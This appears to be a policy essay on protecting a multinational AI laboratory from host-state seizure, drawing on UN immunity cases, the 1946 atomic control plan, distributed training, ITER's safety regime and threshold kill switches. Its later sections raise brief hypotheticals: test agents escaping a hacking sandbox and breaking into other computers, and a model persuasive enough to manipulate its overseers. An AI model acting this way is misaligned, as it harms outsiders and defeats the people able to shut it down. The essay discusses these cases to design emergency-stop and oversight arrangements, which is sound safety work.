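Better drafting would probably not have saved the compound. The UN had a clear convention, a favourable opinion from the World Court and the support of most governments. But Israel wanted the agency gone, so UNRWA could gain nothing by threatening to leave. Israel's most important ally, the United States, had stopped funding UNRWA, which made a serious penalty for Israel unlikely. The Knesset had named UNRWA in the title of its law, so judges could not easily rule, as Palmieri had in New York, that the legislature had not meant the law to affect the organisation.

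### UN staff and offices in Yemen

The Houthi movement has controlled Yemen's capital, Sanaa, since 2014, although most states recognise a rival government. It began detaining UN staff in 2021, detained 13 more in June 2024, and seized the UN human rights office in Sanaa that August. After an Israeli air strike killed the Houthi prime minister in August 2025, Houthi forces raided the offices of the World Food Programme and the children's agency UNICEF and arrested at least 19 people. In October they entered a UN compound and held 20 staff, 15 of them foreigners. Most of the foreigners flew out within days. In December 2025 the UN said that the Houthis were holding 69 of its staff, nearly all of them Yemenis.

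Houthi officials accuse the detainees of spying for Israel and the United States, which the UN denies, and say that immunity does not cover espionage. Their legal claim is partly right, because most UN staff are immune only for their official work. But the secretary-general decides whether to waive an employee's immunity, and a government that suspects a spy should present its evidence to him. An AI laboratory would be a real target for spies, so a host could make the same accusation against the laboratory's staff and sound more credible.

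The UN's remedies did little for the detainees. Yemen is a party to the 1946 convention, but its recognised government does not run the prisons in Sanaa, so a ruling against that government would not free the people held there. The UN suspended travel in Houthi areas in January 2025 and later moved the office of its senior official in Yemen to Aden, which the recognised government controls. It could not easily leave altogether, because millions of people in the north depended on aid.

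This case shows that although a headquarters agreement binds a state, the people who control the site after a coup or during a civil war may not accept that state's promises. Partners choosing a stable host may consider such a case remote. Safeguards that do not depend on the host's consent, such as keeping part of a model in another country, would still work if it happened.

### The loyalty investigations of 1952 and 1953

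In 1952 American investigators pressured the UN through its American employees, without entering its building. A Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury questioned staff in New York about links to the Communist Party. Many refused to answer, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. The UN's immunity did not help them because it covered only their official work, and the questions were about their private politics.

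Secretary-General Trygve Lie asked three lawyers whether he could dismiss Americans who had refused to answer. They said he could, and he did. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all Americans who worked for the UN or applied for jobs there. Lie let Federal Bureau of Investigation agents take fingerprints and interview staff inside the UN headquarters, and because he consented, the building's inviolability did not keep them out. His successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, had the agents leave that November.

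Twenty-one of the dismissed employees went to the UN Administrative Tribunal, the organisation's own court for staff disputes, which ruled for 11 of them in 1953. It ordered the UN to take four back, but Hammarskjöld refused and the tribunal awarded them money instead. The awards to all 11 came to $179,420. The United States objected to paying, so the General Assembly asked the World Court whether the Assembly could refuse. In July 1954 the court advised, by nine votes to three, that it could not. The 11 employees received compensation but did not get their jobs back. The loyalty checks continued until a federal court in Pennsylvania stopped them in 1986.

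The UN Charter's rule against government instructions to staff did not protect the Americans, because Secretary-General Lie dismissed them himself under heavy pressure from the host. The host could therefore remove UN staff by pressuring the Secretary-General to dismiss them.

In the hypothetical laboratory with 500 researchers, the host could use an export order to lock out the 350 foreigners and a loyalty inquiry to target the other 150. The founding treaty could make this harder by barring the director from dismissing anyone on the host's information alone. A panel chosen by all the partners would have to see the evidence first, and the employee would keep pay and access until the panel decided. The host would object to leaving a suspected spy at work, so the panel should be able to suspend access within a day, for a limited period.

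### Who can enforce an immunity

An international organisation cannot sue its host at the World Court, because the court's statute allows only states to be parties to a case. The rule dates from the court's predecessor in the 1920s, when few people thought of organisations as having legal rights of their own. In 1949, a year after the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte was murdered in Jerusalem, the court advised that the UN does have such rights and could claim compensation from the state responsible. The UN asked Israel for $54,628, which Israel paid in 1950. The UN could now make claims, but it still needed the other government to agree to pay or to arbitrate.

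It can also ask the court for an advisory opinion. The General Assembly and the Security Council may ask about any legal question. Other UN bodies and agencies may ask about their own work if the Assembly has authorised them. A joint AI project outside the UN system could not ask for an opinion itself, so its partners would have to persuade a majority of the General Assembly to request one.

An ordinary advisory opinion is not binding, though governments and judges often treat it as the best statement of the law. But when the UN and a member state disagree about the 1946 convention, Section 30 lets the UN ask for an opinion that both must accept as decisive. The state must accept it because it promised to when it joined the convention, although lawyers often call the opinion itself binding. In 1988 and 2024, the General Assembly asked for ordinary opinions.

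A state can avoid this promise by entering a reservation when it joins. Romania had entered one when, in 1989, it prevented Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian writing a UN human rights report, from leaving the country. Because of the reservation, the UN could ask the court only for an ordinary advisory opinion. On 15 December the court advised that Mazilu was entitled to immunity, but Romania's revolution began the next day and made the opinion largely irrelevant. The treaty for an AI project should forbid reservations to its section on disputes.

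The first decisive opinion concerned Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who reported to the UN on the independence of judges. After he criticised Malaysia's courts in a magazine interview, several companies sued him in Malaysia for defamation. The secretary-general certified that he had spoken in his official role, but Malaysian judges did not treat the certificate as conclusive. The UN asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion in August 1998, and in April 1999 the court found that he was immune and that Malaysia had to tell its judges so. A Malaysian court dismissed the first lawsuit in July 2000, three and a half years after it began.

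Partner governments are states, so they can sue the host at the World Court if it has accepted the court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, so a treaty with an American host would need its own clause giving the court jurisdiction. The court can issue interim orders quickly. In March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, whom officials had not told of his right to consular help. The court issued an order within a day, but Arizona executed him that same day. Two years later the court ruled that such orders are binding.

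| Route | Who can start it | Time taken in a real case | What the host did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's own courts | The host, or people and bodies with rights under its law | 100 days (PLO mission) | Obeyed the ruling |
| Arbitration under the headquarters agreement | The organisation or the host | Never began (PLO mission) | Named no arbitrator |
| Ordinary advisory opinion | UN bodies with authority to ask | 55 days (PLO mission), 10 months (UNRWA) | Disregarded it both times |
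| Decisive advisory opinion | UN bodies with authority to ask | Almost 9 months (Cumaraswamy) | Dismissed the first lawsuit 14 months later |
| Case between states | A partner government, if the host has accepted jurisdiction | One day for an interim order (LaGrand) | Went ahead with the execution |
| Negotiation | Either side | 19 days from police entry to signature (ESO) | Signed, in an agreement that also gave it observing time |

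None of these routes can force a powerful host to comply. The Security Council can enforce the World Court's judgments, but not its advisory opinions, and a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself. The United States did this in October 1986, after the court ruled against it in a case brought by Nicaragua.

### What immunity buys

Immunity can delay a host that cares about legality. The PLO kept its office open for the whole 100 days because the government chose to wait for a judge. An AI project could use such a delay to negotiate or to move staff and files. But the host controls how long the delay lasts, and if it decided not to wait for a court, it could copy the model weights before the partners could protest. Immunity therefore protects better against open legal action, such as a bill or a lawsuit, than against a secret order to copy files.

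A treaty also turns a disputed act into a public breach. If it forbids bans on foreign researchers, for example, partners who might otherwise disagree about whether a ban was reasonable security policy can point to the broken promise and agree on a response more easily. In the earlier test of when a host gains by excluding its partners, a penalty of 20 deterred the host only while the project was worth less than 50. If a clear breach persuaded enough partners to act that the penalty rose to 60, the threshold would rise to 150. That would help, but a fast-growing project could pass 150 within a year or two.

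The penalty rises only if governments do more than protest. After the demolition in East Jerusalem, the EU's *Statement by Commissioner Lahbib on the demolition of the UNRWA compound* cited both the 1946 convention and the World Court's opinion. The UN Country Team in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, in its *Statement by the United Nations Country Team* (2026), called the demolition a grave violation of the UN's immunities. Four months later the Israeli government was planning military facilities on the site. Partners in an AI project should agree in advance what measures they will take in response to each kind of breach, because otherwise the host can reasonably expect only statements.

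Where courts are independent, immunity also gives the project a legal argument that judges can act on without waiting for an international tribunal. In New York, this was the only formal route that worked. But someone has to make the argument, and organisations often avoid national courts for fear of seeming to accept their authority. The UN appeared in the PLO case only as a friend of the court, and ESO stayed out of the dispute over its land except to claim immunity. The headquarters agreement should let the project and each partner government ask the host's courts to enforce the project's immunities without waiving any of them. It should also require judges to suspend the disputed order while they decide.

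## Dividing computing power and model weights among countries

Courts can respond only after a host has acted, which may be too late to recover a copied model. Partners can reduce what a host would gain from a seizure by dividing the project's chips and model weights among several countries. American officials developed the reasoning for this in 1946 while planning for atomic plants, but only part of it applies to AI.

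### The atomic plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how the world might control atomic energy. The committee's consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished writing *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that March. The report proposed a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Governments and companies could still do less dangerous work, such as operating small research reactors.

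*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that the proposed Atomic Development Authority could not defend its nuclear plants against the countries that hosted them. A UN guard, it said, would be "little more than a token". It therefore proposed that the Authority's charter set the locations of plants and stockpiles to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. If one government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would still have similar plants on theirs and need not fall behind. The balance would also reassure countries that feared the United States, which had all the large plants at the time.

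A seizure would give the other countries warning too. Only the Authority could lawfully run such plants, so a government that took one over would have no innocent explanation. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls such an act "a clear signal of warlike intent". The planners estimated that the government would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war, and the other countries could use that time to prepare.

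The Authority would lengthen the delay by keeping its stocks of bomb material small and, where possible, "denaturing" them, which meant contaminating the material so that it could fuel a reactor but not a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing later proved technically impossible. The plan would probably have given less warning than its drafters expected.

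The planners also had to weigh security against economics, because countries would want the plants for the large amount of power they would produce as a by-product. They decided to allocate plants among countries on security grounds and let each country choose the sites within its borders. Data centres use electricity instead of supplying it, so distributing them to maintain a strategic balance would put some in places where power is expensive.

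### The objections at the United Nations

Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a modified version of the plan to the UN in June 1946. The talks lasted more than three years and produced no agreement.

The Soviet Union objected to who would run the Authority. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, described it as a sort of international trust, under American control, in which American monopolies would give the orders. He wanted governments to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks before setting up any system of control. Later that year his colleague Andrei Vyshinsky told the General Assembly that the control body could paralyse a country's economy, and that its inspectors would give American commanders a map of Soviet military targets. India asked why uranium should be under international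 ownership when oil was not. Canada and Britain replied that international cooperation always means giving up some sovereignty.

Timing was as much a problem as control. The balance would exist only once the Authority had built plants in other countries, and until then the United States would keep its own. The planners presented this to Americans as an advantage, because the country would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down during the transition. Gromyko complained that the Baruch Plan had a detailed programme for inspecting sources of raw materials but no date for inspecting the plants that made nuclear fuel. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, and the United States could then have withdrawn after giving up very little.

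The negotiators never decided where the plants would go. A United Nations record of the debate lists the plants' location and the distribution of quotas among the important questions still unresolved. The General Assembly approved the majority's plan in 1948 by 40 votes to 6, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved them. Both governments were soon negotiating mainly for propaganda. The failure is therefore poor evidence about whether a strategic balance would have worked. But the Soviet complaint about timing would apply to any AI project whose first large data centre is in its strongest member. The partners could address it by building up their sites at the same pace, so that the American site receives its second shipment of chips only when the sites abroad are running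 their first.

### Dividing the chips

Forethought would put half of the project's compute in the United States and half in other founding states. It gives the United States this much partly because electricity is generally cheaper there than in the other likely founding states, and partly because many of those states would find it harder to expand their supply. However, the draft treaty would allow all the chips to be in the United States, because it places the other half "on the territory of a Founding Member country or countries" and the United States is itself a founding member. A partner should ask for a clause that names the countries and caps the share of each.

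Suppose a training run takes 6 months on all of the project's chips. If the United States hosts half of them and seizes that half, it can do the same run in 12 months. If the eight other founders divide the rest equally, each has a sixteenth of the chips and would need 96 months acting alone. This division would make a seizure by Canada or Germany almost pointless, at least for training new models, but it would only slow the United States down.

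The host can shorten the delay by waiting. Five months into the run, only one month's work remains, and half the chips could finish it in two months. Once the model is complete, there is no delay, whereas the atomic planners counted on a year between seizure and use. A trillion-weight model fits in the memory of a few dozen chips, so any large site could run it. A host with half the chips could start running half as many copies as the whole project could, on the same day it seized them.

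The host's own companies also have chips. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU around 5 per cent, according to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe and what it depends on* (2026). The American and Chinese figures match those in a 2025 survey by Pilz and colleagues. That survey covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, so the figures are rough, but they are good enough to show the size of the problem.

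Suppose the joint project is very large, with 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, and half of that compute is in the United States. The table shows how long the 6-month run would take after a seizure, assuming the extra chips are suitable and work together without loss of efficiency.

| Who trains the model, and with what | Share of world AI compute | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| One of the eight smaller hosts, with its own share | 0.6% | 96 months |
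| United States, with its half of the project | 5% | 12 months |
| United States, adding a fourteenth of its other AI compute | 10% | 6 months |
| United States, adding a quarter of its other AI compute | 22.5% | Under 3 months |
| United States, with all AI compute on its soil | 75% | About 24 days |
| The other founders, with their half of the project | 5% | 12 months |
| The other founders, with all AI compute outside the United States and China | 10% | 6 months |

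The United States would have to redirect only about 7 per cent of its other AI compute to make up for everything it lost abroad. The president might be able to order that under the Defense Production Act. The partners could not catch up even if every country outside the United States and China lent them all its chips.

A ban on outside training does not solve this. Under Forethought's proposal, member countries would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, but their companies would keep data centres to run models for customers. A government that had already broken the treaty could use those chips for training.

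Partners could try to build more data centres abroad, but they have far less capacity now. The EU plans to at least triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Future Society points out that some projections show world compute growing much faster, in which case Europe's share would fall even if the EU met its target. The most ambitious proposals would require more than 50 gigawatts of capacity and give Europe 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, still only a fifth of the current American share.

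Dividing the chips would still make an American seizure more visible. The government would have to give orders to several large companies, whose customers would notice the missing capacity. This is a weaker version of the atomic planners' warning signal, and it helps only if the partners have already decided how to respond. Dividing the chips works much better when all the hosts have modest AI industries, as in a purely European laboratory.

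Even an equal division might not reassure governments for long. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate after an attack, whereas the strategic value of AI has no obvious plateau. Two countries with equal stocks of chips might therefore each worry that the other would make a discovery a month earlier and use it to pull ahead, even though equal stocks of plutonium could leave both feeling safe.

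### Copying the model or splitting it

The partners can divide chips only by putting them in different places, but they can give each country either a full copy of the model weights or a piece that is useless without the other pieces.

Full copies protect against loss, because if a host seizes its site or a fire destroys it, every other partner can carry on with the same model. This arrangement comes closest to the atomic plan, in which each country would have had working plants on its own soil. But every host could also take the model for itself, and its partners might not notice. Thieves from outside the project could also try to steal the model from any of the nine sites.

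Dividing computing power and model weights among countries protects against seizure, because a host state that seizes the site on its territory gets only part of them. But any country that holds an essential part can stop the project by withholding it. It might do so on principle or to get a larger share of the profits.

Forethought suggests encrypting the weights so that six of the nine founders must agree to unlock them, if this proves technically feasible. No host could then use the stored model on its own, and it would take at least four founders to block the others from unlocking it.

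A rough calculation shows how much the threshold helps. Suppose each of nine holders has a 2 per cent chance of turning against the others in a given year. If each country has a full copy, the chance that at least one holder takes the model is about 17 per cent. If the model is split into nine pieces and all are essential, the chance that at least one holder blocks the project is also about 17 per cent. If any six pieces are enough, the chance of a blockage falls to about 0.002 per cent. That last figure assumes that governments decide independently, which they do not. Four allies of the host might refuse together, which would be enough to block the project. The partners should therefore look at which countries tend to act together before they choose the threshold.

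A model is also much easier to split in storage than in use. To run a model in the ordinary way, a site must load all the weights into its chips' memory, where a host that controls the building may be able to copy them. A project that serves customers from every site will therefore have complete models at every site for most of the day, even if it splits its backups carefully. It could limit the damage from a seizure by running its newest model at as few sites as possible and older ones at the others. The atomic planners proposed keeping stocks of bomb material small for similar reasons.

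### Training across distant sites

Dividing the chips would be very expensive if a training run had to stay in one building. Until recently it more or less did.

Training a model across several countries is difficult mostly because of bandwidth. In a common method, each site has a copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites exchange their proposed changes to the weights and average them to keep the copies identical. For a model with a trillion weights, each site has to send about 2 terabytes per step. If a step takes 10 seconds, each site has to send 1.6 terabits per second continuously. A modern transatlantic cable can carry that much, but few projects could afford to reserve so much of its capacity.

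In 2023 Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that needs far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then exchanges the accumulated changes. In their experiments, eight groups of chips that communicated every 500 steps did as well as groups that communicated at every step. In the example above, the sites would exchange 2 terabytes every 5,000 seconds. That takes an average of 3.2 gigabits per second, a connection speed that a well-equipped office building can buy.

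The models in those first experiments were tiny, with at most 400 million weights, but the method has since worked reasonably well on larger ones. In early 2025 the DeepMind team showed that sites could send the changes in small parts while training continued, and could compress each number to four bits. Charles and colleagues (2025) then tested models of up to 10 billion weights and found that the loss of quality from dividing a run shrank as the models grew. In April 2026 Google DeepMind reported training a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. When one site failed, the others kept training, which would help a joint project continue after a seizure.

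Other training runs have crossed borders. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, across three continents. Its chips spent 83 per cent of their time computing when the sites were spread around the world, compared with 96 per cent when they were all in the United States. At 83 per cent, a run that would take 6 months with chips computing constantly would take about 7 months and a week. One of the largest public runs of this kind produced Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections and released in March 2026. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text.

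Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Forethought's draft treaty would require permission for training above 10²⁷ operations, roughly 2,000 times as much. Nobody has publicly shown that DiLoCo works at that scale, so a project that relied on it would be taking a technical risk.

Large companies can instead buy enough bandwidth to link a few giant sites directly. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had connected data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia, roughly 1,100 kilometres apart, to train models together. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the same year that a 10-gigawatt training run across about two dozen linked sites would be feasible. Both examples lie within a single country or continent and assume that one owner controls the network. A joint project would also need cables that no host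 could easily cut.

This progress helps a host as well as its partners. If distant sites can train together, a government can combine the project's seized chips with those of its own companies, even if the chips are spread across a dozen states, which makes the more optimistic rows of the table above more realistic.

DiLoCo also gives every site a full copy of the model, so a project might adopt it for convenience without discussing whether every host should have one. The alternative is to put different layers of the model in different countries. The sites then have to exchange intermediate results for every batch of data, which normally takes too much bandwidth. Ramasinghe and colleagues (2025), at the company Pluralis, compressed these results by up to 99 per cent and trained models with billions of weights over links as slow as 80 megabits per second. If their method works for much larger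 models, a project could train a model that no host ever has in full. But the run would need every site, so any one host could halt it.

### SWIFT: moving data away from a host

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, had to change how it stored messages because a host state used its powers. It had one data centre in the Netherlands and another in Virginia. Each stored every message for 124 days, so that either could take over if the other failed. Because the Virginia centre held a copy of every message, the American authorities could reach even those sent between two European banks.

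After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on SWIFT's American centre. SWIFT complied but negotiated limits, including a rule that analysts could search the data only for terrorism investigations. European governments and the public had no say, and most people learned of the programme from American newspapers in June 2006. European privacy regulators objected, and SWIFT decided to add a centre in Switzerland. From the start of 2010, it kept messages between European banks only in Europe.

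American investigators then needed a treaty. The European Parliament rejected an interim agreement in February 2010, by 378 votes to 196, and approved a revised one in July. Under the revised agreement, Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request before SWIFT sends the data. American access continued after the move, but Europeans gained a vote on the terms, which they had not had while the data was in Virginia.

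SWIFT took three and a half years to make the change after the programme became public. That delay was tolerable because old payment messages lose much of their value and new ones arrive every day. An AI project could not recover in the same way, because a host that had copied the project's best model would still have it after the move. The partners therefore have to decide where full copies will go before they train the model.

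The United States could also threaten SWIFT with penalties no matter where SWIFT kept its data. In November 2018, SWIFT cut off a number of Iranian banks after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, even though the EU opposed those sanctions. Partners who move an AI project's model weights out of the United States would similarly still depend on American chips and software. The Future Society notes that a bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 would let the Commerce Department license remote access to American technology. Under such a law, German engineers might need permission to use the American half of a joint project from Berlin.

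### Nexperia: two governments and one production line

Nexperia shows what can happen when two countries each have a part of the production process that the other needs. The company is based in the Netherlands, belongs to the Chinese group Wingtech, and makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. Its European factories produce the silicon wafers, and plants in Asia cut them up and package the chips. About 70 per cent of its output passed through China.

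On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the 1952 emergency law to give himself the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. He feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court soon suspended the chief executive. The minister did not take ownership of the company, and its factories kept working.

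China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's plants in China. Within weeks carmakers were running short of Nexperia's chips, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. Nexperia's Dutch management then stopped sending wafers to its largest Chinese plant, which it accused of not paying. China began to allow civilian exports again in November, after Trump and Xi Jinping met. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after he issued it. The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into how the company had been run.

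The Dutch government had legal authority over all of Nexperia but could not make its plant in Dongguan ship chips. China could keep the finished chips but needed European wafers to make more. Either country could stop production but could not run all of it alone. An AI project that trained its models in one country and tested or served them in another would put its two hosts in the same position.

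The division made the consequences of the Dutch order worse, but did not prevent the order. The minister may have underestimated China's response or thought the technology worth the risk. Either way, partners cannot assume that a host will not seize its part of a project just because that part is useless alone. Each side's power to block the other can also fade, because each has a reason to replace what the other supplies. Nexperia's Chinese business, for example, began looking for Chinese wafer suppliers.

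Much of the damage fell on customers who had no part in the dispute. If hospitals and ministries in the partner countries come to depend on a joint project's models, a dispute between two hosts could cut them off, as happened to the carmakers. An older model that each partner can run domestically would help these users get through the first weeks of a cutoff.

### More sites to guard and more hosts to trust

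Each additional host country adds another government, another set of courts and another site that spies can try to enter. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines these risks from the American perspective, listing theft and sabotage, the host's legal powers, long-term dependence on the host, and physical attack. Even close allies may have laws that compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. The paper begins a longer project with funding from Google's charitable arm and does not yet estimate how likely each danger is.

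Poor security at one site can undo good security at the others, since a thief needs only one full copy. It can also prevent the division. The Future Society warns that foreign companies, or the governments that license them, may refuse to put frontier model weights in Europe if they think adversaries could steal them there. The partners would need a common security standard and the right to inspect each other's sites. Some chips are also easy to steal. Brookings notes that smugglers can move standalone processors such as Nvidia's H100 fairly easily, while the much larger Cerebras chips are harder to steal.

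A treaty with the host cannot remove the danger of war. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East and interrupted their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because the site supported American military and intelligence operations. A joint project whose models helped any member's armed forces would give an enemy the same reason to attack.

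Reinforced buildings, underground halls and air defences would help, but they are expensive, and Brookings doubts that they would reliably stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. An attacker can also target the transformers or cooling instead of the chips. Amazon's three damaged sites suggest that spreading sites across several regions protects better against such attacks than spreading them across several countries in one region. A single huge site in a safe country is less exposed to foreign drones, but losing it would end the project.

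The partners therefore need enough hosts to keep going after losing one, without adding so many that they cannot guard them. For a 6-month run on equal sites, in countries with few other AI chips, the trade-off looks like this:

| Number of equal sites | Time for one host alone | Time for the remaining partners together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 18 months | 9 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 8 months |
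| 9 | 54 months | Just under 7 months |

With two equal sites, a host that seizes one can train models as fast as its partners. With three sites, the partners can train twice as fast as the host, and with four, three times as fast. Adding more sites saves the partners little time but keeps raising the risk of theft. If each site holds a full copy of the model weights and has a 2 per cent chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 6 per cent with three sites, 8 per cent with four and 17 per cent with nine.

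Three or four large sites in different regions would therefore suit most such projects better than a site in every member state. Members without a site would probably object, because they would be paying for data centres that only other governments could seize. The partners could give them pieces of the encrypted backup, which cost almost nothing to store and would let them help stop a host from decrypting it.

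## Planning for emergencies and for a seizure

Immunities and divided model weights make it harder for a host's officials to take a model, but they could also make it harder to stop a dangerous one. If the project's AI escaped control, the host's citizens could be among its first victims. The host's police and power company might be the only ones able to shut the machines down in time. A government that had given up the right to shut them down would struggle to defend its decision to voters.

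An AI laboratory can harm outsiders by accident. Suppose it is testing how well its AI agents can hack, and the agents escape the test environment and break into another company's computers. The victim may notice the attack and tell the host state before the laboratory realizes that its own agents are responsible. Under an ordinary inviolability clause, the laboratory's director, still believing that nothing was wrong, could keep the host's inspectors out.

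### How ITER combines immunity with the host's safety law

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Their founding agreement, printed in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006), gives ITER immunities but still requires it to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation, public health, licensing, the environment and protection from malicious acts. ITER's council needs Euratom's agreement for any decision on these subjects. Euratom may not withdraw, but any other member may give notice after ten years.

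France signed a separate headquarters agreement with ITER in 2007. The text, in the Journal officiel's *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (2008), protects ITER's premises and property in the usual way, but it also lets French inspectors in:

- The inspectors and ITER's director general agree on a programme of visits, some of them unannounced. For nuclear safety it began at between five and ten a year. The director general counts as having consented to all of them.
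- France may presume consent in a fire or similar event that threatens public safety or needs immediate action.
- If ITER breaks the safety rules and the two sides cannot agree on a remedy in time, France may impose protective measures. In an emergency it may suspend the site's operation, and if the danger is serious and imminent it may do so at once.

France used its licensing powers in 2022. ITER had asked the nuclear regulator, ASN, in February 2021 for permission to start assembling the reactor's core, a hold point that ITER could not pass without ASN's agreement. ASN (2022) refused on 25 January. ITER had not shown that it could limit workers' exposure to radiation or finished designing the shielding, whose weight affects the reactor's supports. The first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the plasma, also had the wrong dimensions. ASN asked for a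 complete new file and urged ITER to avoid hard-to-reverse work on those sections.

In *The next step in ITER licensing*, ITER's head of safety and quality, Perrier (2022), called hold points a customary part of nuclear regulation and said the refusal had not yet affected the schedule, because ITER was still months away from the first irreversible weld. By the end of the year, according to ASN, ITER had announced defects that needed repairs, including in a section it had already lowered into the reactor pit. ITER has since dropped its plan to weld the sections in groups and will wait until all of them are in place, according to its *Machine assembly*. The regulator has made concessions too. In April 2026, according to ITER (2026), ASN's successor agreed to exempt the vessel from ordinary pressure-equipment rules.

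France therefore stopped a critical step in an international project without seizing anything, and the other members accepted it. But France had no reason to want a half-built reactor for itself, and Europe pays nearly half the construction cost, so Europe loses the most from a delay. ASN also took almost a year to decide, whereas a regulator facing a runaway AI might have an hour.

An AI project should change some of the French terms before copying them. The terms cover protection from malicious acts, which for a reactor includes guarding nuclear material. A host could stretch the same words to cover espionage at an AI laboratory, then lock out foreign researchers as a safety measure. French inspectors who find a fault at ITER may keep returning, with no final date, until they and the director general agree that it has been fixed. France can also amend its safety laws at any time. The AI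 project's agreement should name specific dangers, give every order an expiry date, and apply only rules that also bind the host's own AI companies.

### Rules for a lawful emergency entry

A clause along these lines would let the host stop a dangerous model without giving it a way to take one:

> The head of the host's AI safety regulator may order an emergency entry if a model is causing serious harm outside the laboratory, or is about to, and the project has not stopped it within 30 minutes of being asked. Officials may switch off machines, cut network links and rescue people. They may not copy, read, run or remove any model. Two observers from other partner states will accompany them. The officials will leave once the danger has passed, and in any case within 72 hours. If the host excludes the observers or its officials stay longer, the partners may treat the entry as a seizure.

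The 30 minutes are there because most emergencies should not need an entry. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how an American government project could stop its training runs. Any technician could halt a run through a single duty officer, but keeping it halted for more than an hour would need approval from someone more senior. A joint project could use the same scheme, with duty officers from a different partner state on each shift. The one-hour limit would also reduce the damage if a technician stopped a run on secret instructions from their government.

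An independent regulator should sign the order to enter, rather than a minister, who has more to gain from the model. The host's defence ministry and intelligence services could pass on warnings but should not take part in the entry. The clause leaves out national security as a reason for entry because a host could use it to justify almost anything. But the regulator must be able to overrule the director, who may be the last to learn that something is wrong.

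Officials do not need a copy of a model to switch it off. The ban on running the model also protects the officials. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may become persuasive enough to manipulate the people who deal with it, and so would keep the duty officer away from it. Investigators will still want records of what the model did. The project's staff can save these to sealed drives, which the host's experts and the observers then open together.

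When the 72 hours are up, the officials have to leave, but the model stays off. Before restarting it, the project should have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe. A panel of engineers chosen in advance by all the partners would judge it. If the panel approved a restart and the host still refused, the host could keep the model from running on its soil but would have to let the partners move it to another site. If the host objected that a dangerous model is just as dangerous abroad, the partners could keep the weights encrypted and divided until a tribunal had ruled, which would satisfy a host that only wanted the model stopped.

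The tribunal should also review the entry itself. The host should pay for the lost time if its regulator acted in bad faith, but not for an honest mistake, because fear of a large bill could make regulators hesitate. Switching off one site doesn't stop copies elsewhere, so every partner should promise to halt the same model in its own territory when any host's regulator declares an emergency. The host could abuse this by declaring repeated emergencies, so a second declaration about the same model should need the panel's approval.

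### Kill switches

The partners may need their own way to stop the machines if a host seizes them. Bostrom suggests giving each of M countries a cryptographic key for sending signed messages to the data centres at regular intervals. The data centres run only while messages from at least N countries arrive, so a country that wants to stop them withholds its message.

Suppose Forethought's nine founding states hold the keys, so M = 9, and the data centre needs messages from four of them, so N = 4. The machines keep running if five countries withhold their messages, but stop if a sixth does, because only three messages then arrive. In general, it takes M − N + 1 countries to stop them. This matches Bostrom's example, in which any two-thirds of the countries can halt the data centres. The host holds one of the nine keys and will always send its own message, so it needs only three of its eight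 partners to keep sending theirs.

The table shows the results for other values of N. It assumes that each partner has an 80 per cent chance of withholding after a seizure and, in an ordinary year, a 5 per cent chance of wanting to stop the machines to extract a concession.

| Messages needed (N) | Partners who must withhold | Partners the host needs on its side | Chance of stopping the machines after a seizure | Chance in a year that enough partners want a concession |
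|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 8 | Almost 100% | 34% |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 99% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 80% | Under 0.001% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 17% | Under 0.001% |

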